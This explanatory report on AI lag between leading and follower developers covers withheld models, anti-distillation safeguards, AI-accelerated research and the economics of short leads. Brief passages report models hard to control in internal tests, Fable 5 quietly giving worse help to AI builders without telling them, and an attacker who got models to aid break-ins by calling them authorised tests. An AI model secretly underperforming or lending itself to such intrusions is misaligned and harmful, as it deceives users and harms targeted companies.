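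## What could lengthen the lag: withheld models, restricted access and AI-run research

Most lags measured so far start on the day a leading company released a model. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and they may have better models that nobody outside has seen. The internal frontier consists of the most capable models leading developers hold, released or not. Leaders could get further ahead of followers by holding models back for longer, or by making the models they sell harder to learn from. They could also use their best models to speed up their own research, so that each month of lead represents more progress.

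### Models that leaders hold back

Suppose a leader's staff start using a model W months before its release, and a follower matches it L months after the release. Then

lag behind the internal frontier = L + W

If the follower also uses its model internally before releasing it, that wait comes off the total.

A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, shows how much release delays can matter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point above Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for this difference in release delays, the discussion puts the true gap at about six months.

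Mythos Preview is also the model for which W is best documented. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff first spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage the company's own systems, then opened it to internal use on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Roughly 50 partner organisations got access for defensive security work, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more on 2 June. A week later, the public could buy Claude Fable 5. W was therefore six weeks for the first partners and three and a half months for everyone else. (Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale.)

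Counting from February lengthens the projected lag before a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview overall from 11 months to more than 12, and GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity from five months to six and a half. When Moonshot released K2.6, it was six ECI points below the best closed model on sale but about nine below Mythos Preview, based on scaling01's estimate that Mythos Preview scores 161.

Mythos Preview was also an unusually large step. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, converts the model's ECI gain over Opus 4.6 into time horizons. It estimates that the length of task a model could complete half the time rose from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The 87-hour estimate is an extrapolation well beyond what METR can measure reliably, but withholding a model for a few months clearly holds back more capability when the model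 is a big jump.

Holding a model back doesn't necessarily lengthen the real lag, though. If Moonshot would have finished its next model on the same day regardless, a three-month delay at Anthropic shortens the lag between releases (L) by three months, lengthens the withholding period (W) by three, and leaves the total unchanged. Moonshot appears to be catching up only because Anthropic released later. Withholding sets followers back only to the extent that they learn from released models, either by seeing what is possible or by training on the models' answers.

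The simple model from the discussion of distillation gives a rough idea of how fast this would happen. If followers can learn only from the leader's public models, and the leader permanently delays its releases by W months, both followers in that example eventually fall W months further behind. After a year, the follower that mostly copies has fallen back by about 86 per cent of that amount, and the one that relies mostly on its own research by about 63 per cent. A single delay of a few months would therefore hurt the second follower much less than a permanent policy.

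By November 2026, W may have been growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that the companies have struggled to control these models in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

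These accounts come from unnamed people, but there is no doubt that an internal frontier exists. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders lack the dates needed to calculate W for the newest models. W has no end for a model that a company never releases.

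Withholding a model costs the leader sales. Ordinary customers could not buy Anthropic's strongest model for 105 days, and the company backed its restricted programme with $100 million in free usage, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep the model to themselves and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. That would recover some of the revenue while giving rivals much less to learn from than open-ended access would.

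### Released models that are harder to learn from

A company that sells access to its model can still limit how much rivals learn from it. Leading companies hide the model's raw reasoning, check who is opening accounts, refuse service in some countries and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk. Hiding the reasoning probably matters most, because DeepSeek's small student models improved so much when they trained on worked solutions. But customers still need answers, explanations and working code, all of which are useful training data.

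Anthropic went further with Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that programs called classifiers check each request and flag any that seem to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or the building of cutting-edge AI. Fable 5 then either refuses the request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to look for malicious use.

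At first, Anthropic had Fable 5 give worse help to people building advanced AI without telling them. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed the system so that it always notifies users. The article still objects to the restriction, comparing it to Microsoft barring developers from using Windows to write competing programs. Anthropic warns that its classifiers can also wrongly interfere with honest customers' work.

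The strictest option is to sell only to approved customers. Anthropic sells a version of the same model without some of these safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to organisations it has vetted. A couple of hundred organisations are much easier to monitor than the general public, but selling only to them is much less profitable.

Governments can also cut off access. According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government lifted export controls on it. Fable 5 was also unavailable for a time. In that case the restriction affected Anthropic's paying customers as well as any followers.

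There is little evidence on how well these measures work, and what exists is discouraging for the leaders. Regional limits at least inconvenienced DeepSeek, which had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China to test it. But the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, despite its classifiers, to build Kimi K3. Either the safeguards did not stop Moonshot from collecting useful answers, or Moonshot got within about four months of the frontier without distilling Fable 5. Safeguards might still have made copying slower or more expensive, but nobody has measured the effect.

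Perfect safeguards might not have delayed K3 for long either, if distillation during post-training saved Moonshot two to four months at most. They would delay a follower with a weaker research team for longer.

A classifier also can't distinguish hacking from authorised testing without information about the user's intentions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a not very skilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker described the work as authorised testing, and the two models flagged a total of only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Distillation is probably even harder to detect from a single request, because a mathematics problem looks the same whether it comes from a student or from a rival building a training set.

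Uren concludes that restricting frontier models is futile because everyone will eventually run a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer. This is a strong argument about security policy, since a criminal needs only a model that is good enough. It is a weaker argument about the leaders' advantage, because the leaders will have better models by the time followers match Mythos 5, and they may have wanted only a few extra months of delay.

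### Followers that close their own models

The lag of open-weight models can also grow if followers stop publishing their weights. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Alibaba released the closed Qwen3.7-Max in May, which is why Chinese models passed Gemini 3 Pro two months before open-weight models did. Well before Meta released the closed Muse Spark, it reportedly discussed dropping Llama 4 Behemoth, a large open-weight model, in favour of a closed one.

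Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro both had open weights, however, so there was no general retreat from openness in 2026. Epoch AI notes that government strategy and chief executives' beliefs also affect whether developers release weights, so a trend in either direction could easily reverse.

A wider move to closed models would affect development as well as the statistics. People in the industry told AI Proem that Moonshot and Z.ai built on DeepSeek's designs. If that is true, the other Chinese companies would progress more slowly without DeepSeek's publications. American companies would also lose ideas they have been getting for free, so it is hard to say which side would lose more.

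### When AI speeds up the leader's research

The third possibility, AI-run research, could widen the gap in capability even if the lag in months stays the same. Suppose AI helps a leader improve its models m times as fast as before, while followers still copy each advance after four months. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 4m months. If m is 2, the follower faces twice the old gap.

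The best evidence on m comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

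The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR dates each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it, so the measurement tracks the internal frontier rather than the public one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results, and the last column below converts them into the amount of progress in a four-month lag.

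| Analysis | m | Progress in a four-month lag, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Main analysis (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 11.6 |

The main interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, fit the data about equally well and give a much wider range, 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger than it was. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

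Other estimates from 2026 tend to rise over the year. In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to factors other than AI-run research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from that spring, argued that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below 2, though METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for this risk.

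METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR took no payment for the work, but it did not try the unreleased models itself. The redactions are also a small example of how a leading developer can preserve followers' lag by withholding the kind of clues that helped DeepSeek rebuild o1.

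### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

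For AI to double the overall pace, it has to speed up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

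pace of better methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute fixed, doubling or tripling the pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are used up first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures are surprisingly close, but staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, so the poll figure is very loose evidence.

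Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiment compute was probably not fixed. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding does not settle the matter because it concerned growth in training compute, not experiment compute.

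Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which is close to Cotra's:

pace of better methods ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

It also shows that AI-run research might leave a follower's pace relative to the leader unchanged. A company with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute and the same effective labour would improve its methods about 35 per cent as fast. If AI then makes both companies' researchers ten times as productive, both speed up 3.5-fold, and the follower still moves at 35 per cent of the leader's pace. To match the leader's pace through labour alone, the follower would need 6.6 times the leader's effective labour.

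In practice a follower would probably get less help from AI than the leader does. Its models are weaker, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best ones. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the shortage of chips matters even more, because downloading a model's weights doesn't provide extra computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in algorithms also depends on investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress from software alone in its model. The paper predates the acceleration METR describes.

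### Whether followers speed up too

Followers can also use AI in their research. They can run open-weight models on their own chips or pay for a leader's public model, although Fable 5 passes detailed questions about building advanced AI to Opus 4.8. The table shows how much the followers' response affects the lag. In every case the follower starts four months behind, and in every case except the first, the leader's pace doubles for a year.

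| What happens | Lag after a year | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 4 months | 4 |
| Follower copies each advance four months later | 4 months | 8 |
| Follower continues at its own old pace | 8 months | 16 |
| Follower's pace doubles too | 2 months | 4 |

The last row shows that faster research everywhere would make the lag look shorter, even if the follower got no closer in capability. The actual outcome is likely to fall between the second row and the last. If models of equal quality help researchers equally, followers get the same help as the leader's staff, but L + W months later.

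The public record doesn't yet show the leaders pulling away. The lag in released models fell from about eight months at the end of 2025 to between four and six in the summer of 2026, even though Anthropic was supposedly moving twice as fast during that period. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a partial explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the same rate, but Mowshowitz thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. Followers may also have sped up, or the true m may be closer to 1.4 than to 2.

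If the acceleration is mostly in unreleased models, the usual lag misses most of the leaders' advantage. If a follower is four months behind public models and the leader holds its models back for as long as Anthropic held back the Mythos class, the follower is seven and a half months behind the internal frontier. With an m of 1.9, the leader makes about 14 months of progress at the old pace in that time. This is an illustration, not a measurement, because the numbers come from different companies and dates.

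The gap would keep growing if m kept growing. Cotra warns that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But new ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace of progress doubled. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Forecasts have not been reliable either. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

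## What a lead of months earns a company

A leading developer spends billions of dollars on a new model, and rivals usually match it within a year. To make a profit, the developer must earn that money back before rivals catch up or keep enough customers afterwards.

### The break-even lag

Suppose a developer spends F on a new model and sells S dollars' worth of access to it a year. The margin, m, is the share of those sales left after paying for the computers that run the model. In the harshest case, the margin vanishes on the day a rival matches the model, because customers can then buy the same thing elsewhere at cost. The developer breaks even if

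lag ≥ F / (m × S)

With invented figures of $10 billion for F, 50 per cent for m and $60 billion a year for S, the model earns $30 billion a year and pays for itself in four months. The developer makes a profit of $10 billion if rivals need eight months to match the model, but loses $5 billion if they need only two.

The lag in this formula ends when any rival offers an equal model, so it can be much shorter than the American lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI reached about the same ECI level in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, so each had an equal rival almost from the start, however far behind the Chinese companies were.

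In practice, customers don't all leave when a match appears. Some have contracts, some would have to retest software they built around one model, and some have rules against using Chinese suppliers. If the developer keeps a share r of its margin for another T months, the condition becomes

lag ≥ F / (m × S) − r × T

A company that keeps a quarter of its margin for another year earns as much as it would from three months at full margin. In the hypothetical example, this cuts the break-even lag from four months to one.

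For the hardest tasks, customers may pay only for the best model on the market, so they have no reason to switch to a rival that has only matched the leader's previous model. If the leader always releases a new model before rivals match its current one, it keeps these customers. Suppose all the customers in the example are like this and the developer releases a new model every six months, each costing $10 billion. The developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year if rivals need at least six months to match each model, and breaks even if they need four.

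Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year knew in detail how the new product or process worked. AI followers seem to be faster. In 2026 their best models were mostly four to eight months behind, and that lag covers the time to a working equivalent, whereas Mansfield measured only the time until rivals had the information. An industrial firm often had extra time while its rivals built factories or worked around its patents.

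### How fast the price of a capability falls

Prices for an old capability fall very quickly, though it is harsh to assume that margins on it vanish. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in early 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

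The fall is steepest at first, at 66 per cent every three months, and slows to 32 per cent two years later. At the initial rate, the cost drops to about a quarter of its original level in four months, which is the short end of the followers' usual lag in 2026. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove that premium.

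Prices can fall without margins falling, because the cost of running models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* puts the price decline at five- to tenfold a year and attributes only part of it to economic forces such as competition. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so some of the decline may be a subsidy. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries and human checking, which probably get cheaper more slowly than benchmark answers do.

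Drawing on the same figures, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they appear to, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is one of OpenAI's own models. This is a good reason to think leaders can keep customers who don't need the newest model. It is weaker evidence about profit, since a company that charges one seven-hundredth as much per question needs far lower costs, far more questions, or both to stay profitable.

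Followers still charge much less than leaders. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in September 2026 that a standard task cost 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the top tier of Claude, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？*, 2026). Quality explains only part of that difference. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models 70 to 90 per cent cheaper than equally capable closed ones. Closed models have kept customers despite these discounts, which suggests that customers don't all switch as soon as an equally capable open model appears.

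Some followers raised their prices in 2026. Z.ai did so three times, MiniMax doubled its prices, and Moonshot charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its predecessor. Use of Z.ai's platform still grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, according to *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*, a Chinese newspaper report (李, 2026). Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that this doesn't yet prove pricing power, and that the test will be whether customers keep paying once competition increases and chips are less scarce.

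### Who does the work and who gets paid

On some platforms, followers' models already handle most of the usage. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one service. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens and led for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Epoch AI warns that such figures can mislead because, for example, most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter.

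Followers' share of spending is much smaller. 李 reports on a survey of businesses by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) gives figures from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers. The last column below compares the groups' ratios of spending share to token share.

| Data | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price per token, relative to open |
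|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, earlier figure | 11% | 6% | 1.9 times |
| Menlo, 2026 | 19% | 4% | 5.6 times |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | At least 9.8 times |

In Menlo's data, businesses moved more of their work to open models, yet the premium they paid for closed ones nearly tripled, probably because they divided the work between them differently. Zhang Youyu of Peking University told 李 that OpenAI and Anthropic handle the valuable, complex reasoning tasks, while Chinese models mostly do bulk jobs such as collecting information from web pages, for which customers will pay less per token.

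Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, spends about $700 a month on AI. He spends $500 of it on Claude and ChatGPT, which he uses for the hardest planning and for checking results. The other $200 goes to models from MiniMax, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi, which do about 90 per cent of the tasks. He therefore pays more than 20 times as much per task for the American models. One person's spending can't represent a market, but it shows how a follower can get most of the work while the leaders still get most of the money.

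Company revenues show the same imbalance. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12), as listed in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $34 |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | $4 billion | – |
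| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | – |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | $50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $163 |

The six Chinese companies together earn a tenth as much as the two American ones. ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures mostly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI business. DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain, and an Epoch AI study estimates it at about $1 billion, which would halve the company's valuation multiple. Investors still pay more for a dollar of Moonshot's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's. This suggests they don't expect the leaders to keep all the profitable business, though small, fast-growing companies often have high valuations relative to their sales.

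Open-weight developers also lose sales to companies that host their models. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, describes Epoch's findings on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, released on 26 August 2026. Z.ai published the weights and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price at the same time. Other companies began selling access within hours. There were 12 after a day and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent. Its daily volume fell by 70 per cent, although total use of the model rose by 17 per cent. Epoch's study also estimates that only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

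This is close to the harshest case in the break-even formula, because the competing product was identical. Closed models don't face quite the same problem, because a rival with an equal benchmark score still differs in its strengths and behavior, and a customer has to find out whether it works as well for a particular job.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale, gave outsiders a detailed view of a leader's finances. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If revenue grows 12-fold while the cost of a new model grows fourfold and the margin stays the same, the break-even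 lag shrinks by two-thirds.

We can use the formula to make a rough estimate for Anthropic by assuming that half of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter went to serving customers and half to developing models, a split like OpenAI's in 2025. Anthropic would then have had about $12 billion left after serving its customers, and would have spent about $5 billion of it on development compute. Between five and six weeks of sales would therefore have paid for the quarter's development compute.

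The calculation leaves out salaries, marketing and other costs. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which The Straits Times links to higher spending on short-term computing capacity. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from accounting charges tied to its rising valuation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Either way, Anthropic was operating close to break-even even with a full quarter of sales, so it had little room for a period in which customers stopped paying extra for its models.

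Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion of that, roughly a year's revenue at the same rate, is due before September 2027. The company was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so its investors were also counting on much higher sales. But growth slowed in the third quarter, amid competition from OpenAI and cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

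### DeepSeek-R1 and the markets

In investors' most famous response to a follower, Nvidia's market value fell by a record $589 billion on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The asset manager Robeco writes in *Economic AI* that investors worried cheaper technology would undermine the economics of the American leaders' models. Robeco adds that later research found DeepSeek's cost advantage "highly exaggerated", and Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

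Even an accurate cost figure would not have shown whether cheaper training was bad for Nvidia, which sells chips rather than models. Developers could need fewer chips, or more of them could afford to train. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month before the fall, so R1's quality and sudden popularity probably moved the market as much as its cost did. The fear of weak demand for chips was wrong, at least for the next two years, since the leaders' compute spending grew several-fold. By late October 2026, investors had nearly the opposite worry and were selling technology shares because companies were investing enormous sums without clear signs of a return.

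One sharp fall can't show how markets usually respond to followers. Björkegren's event study covers 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. It extends earlier work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term American government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets at the current price) fell around releases of mostly closed models.

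The study follows yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 after it. Because many of these periods overlap, it estimates the effects of both kinds of release together:

daily change in yield = usual trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + noise

Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by a total of 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points over the days around a typical closed release and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around a typical open one. The difference is statistically clear, but the rise around open releases is borderline by itself and weakens in some of the checks. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. Openness explained the pattern better than the models' performance, their distance from the frontier, or whether an open model came from China.

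Björkegren offers several explanations. Open models may let many more companies invest in AI, and their borrowing would push yields up. Markets may instead expect open and closed models to have different effects on growth, or on the chance of an extreme outcome. Release dates may also have coincided with other news. The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. Andrews and Farboodi's results imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25 per cent.

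Bond yields also don't measure the leaders' profits. Share prices are more relevant, but the study's results for them are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With the 2025 releases included, Google's and Amazon's shares did slightly better around open releases. Cloud companies can earn money by hosting open models, so a follower's success needn't hurt them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most to lose, had no publicly traded shares during the period.

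### Whether models become a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever makes it, such as wheat, so sellers can charge little more than it costs to produce. The case that AI models are becoming commodities rests on the short lag and falling prices. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from the short lag of small open models that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. The company would have to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

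The leaders' revenue is the main evidence that short leads are valuable. Followers have matched one model after another since 2024, yet customers still pay Anthropic and OpenAI about ten times as much as the six Chinese companies combined. Repeated short leads explain this better than any single lead could. Anthropic's plans depend on such leads. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

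Distribution, a company's existing access to customers, seems worth less by itself. 张 reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's has 130 million, but few users of such apps pay. About 6 per cent of the users of MiniMax's consumer apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the gross margin on those apps was 4.7 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent on its services for developers and businesses. ChatGPT has more users, but only about 5 per cent of them paid in 2025. Distribution helps more when a company has something else to sell. Alibaba, for instance, can use its models to bring customers to its cloud business.

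Customer data could also strengthen a lead if training on it improves the model and a better model attracts more users. But there is little evidence that this keeps leaders ahead, and businesses that pay for privacy may limit what a developer can do with their data.

Both accounts can be right, because the hardest work can still earn a premium while routine work becomes a commodity. The leaders' profits therefore depend on how much work stays hard enough to need the newest model. If Garcia's remaining 10 per cent of tasks also moves to cheaper models, the leaders will stop earning back what they spend to stay ahead, unless customers find new and harder uses for the next model.

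The followers' finances are also precarious. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that Chinese AI companies are well behind their American peers in revenue and profitability, and that their continued expansion probably depends on the stock market. MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. Prices that are too low to support a leader may also be too low to support its followers, which would stop closing the gap if they ran out of money.

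Some followers are trying to collect more of the revenue their models generate. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services on the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds. Goldman Sachs thinks other Chinese developers could also charge cloud platforms, according to *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026). Such terms may not be enforceable, because it is still unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted. If they are enforceable, hosting companies will have to pass on some of the cost, and the leaders will face less pressure to cut prices.

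## What a lag of months does to a country's share of world output

A lead of a few months can change a country's share of world output significantly only if economies grow very fast while the lead lasts. At today's growth rates, a seven-month lead would barely change that share. If AI made output double every three months, the same lead could raise a country's share from a quarter to well over half.

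### A fixed lag at different growth rates

Suppose AI makes the leading country's output double every D months, and the rest of the world follows the same path L months later. The leader grows alone for L months, which multiplies its output by 2^(L/D). After that everyone grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays the same. A leader that started with a share s of world output now has

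share = s × 2^(L/D) / (s × 2^(L/D) + 1 − s)

The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind US models on average since 2023. If output doubled every seven months, the US would double its output once before any other country's began to grow. Its 25 units would become 50 while the others still had 75, raising its share to 40 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other growth rates and lags.

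| Time for output to double | Share with a 4-month lag | Share with a 7-month lag | Share with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth a year) | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| 2.6 years (30% growth a year) | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| 1 year | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 6 months | 35% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 months | 46% | 63% | 84% |
| 1 month | 84% | 98% | Over 99% |

The growth rate in the first row is close to the current one. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year but says* (2026). At that rate, a seven-month lead adds about 0.3 percentage points to the leader's share.

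*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) calls growth of more than 30 per cent a year "explosive". Growth of 30 per cent is roughly ten times today's rate, but it would raise the share of a leader with a seven-month lead to only 28 per cent of world output. To produce most of the world's output, the leader would have to triple its own before the others start. Its output would have to double about every 4.4 months with a seven-month lag, or about every 2.5 months with a four-month lag.

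A fixed lag adds less to the leader's share of world output when growth slows, because the gain depends on how much the leader grows over the length of the lag. If growth returned to 3 per cent a year and the lag stayed at seven months, the leader's share would fall back to about 25 per cent.

### When growth itself speeds up

The table assumes that output doubles at a steady pace, but growth might keep accelerating instead, as it did for most of history. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose.

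AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build more AI systems even if it doesn't raise more children. Davidson finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were much more sceptical. On average they forecast that output per person would grow 2.1 per cent a year, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that the average rate up to 2100 would stay below 5 per cent. However, they weren't asked about explosive growth or shown the older data.

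The simplest accelerating path is a hyperbola:

output = constant / τ

Here τ is the time left before the path's limit, the date at which the formula gives infinite output. Output doubles each time τ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower L months behind on the same path has τ + L months left, so the leader's output has gained on the follower's by

leader's multiple = (τ + L) / τ = 1 + L/τ

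The multiple replaces 2^(L/D) in the share formula. With a starting share of 25 per cent and a lag of seven months, the formula gives these results.

| Time left (τ) | Time until output next doubles | Leader's multiple | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 1.06 | 26% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1.29 | 30% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.58 | 35% |
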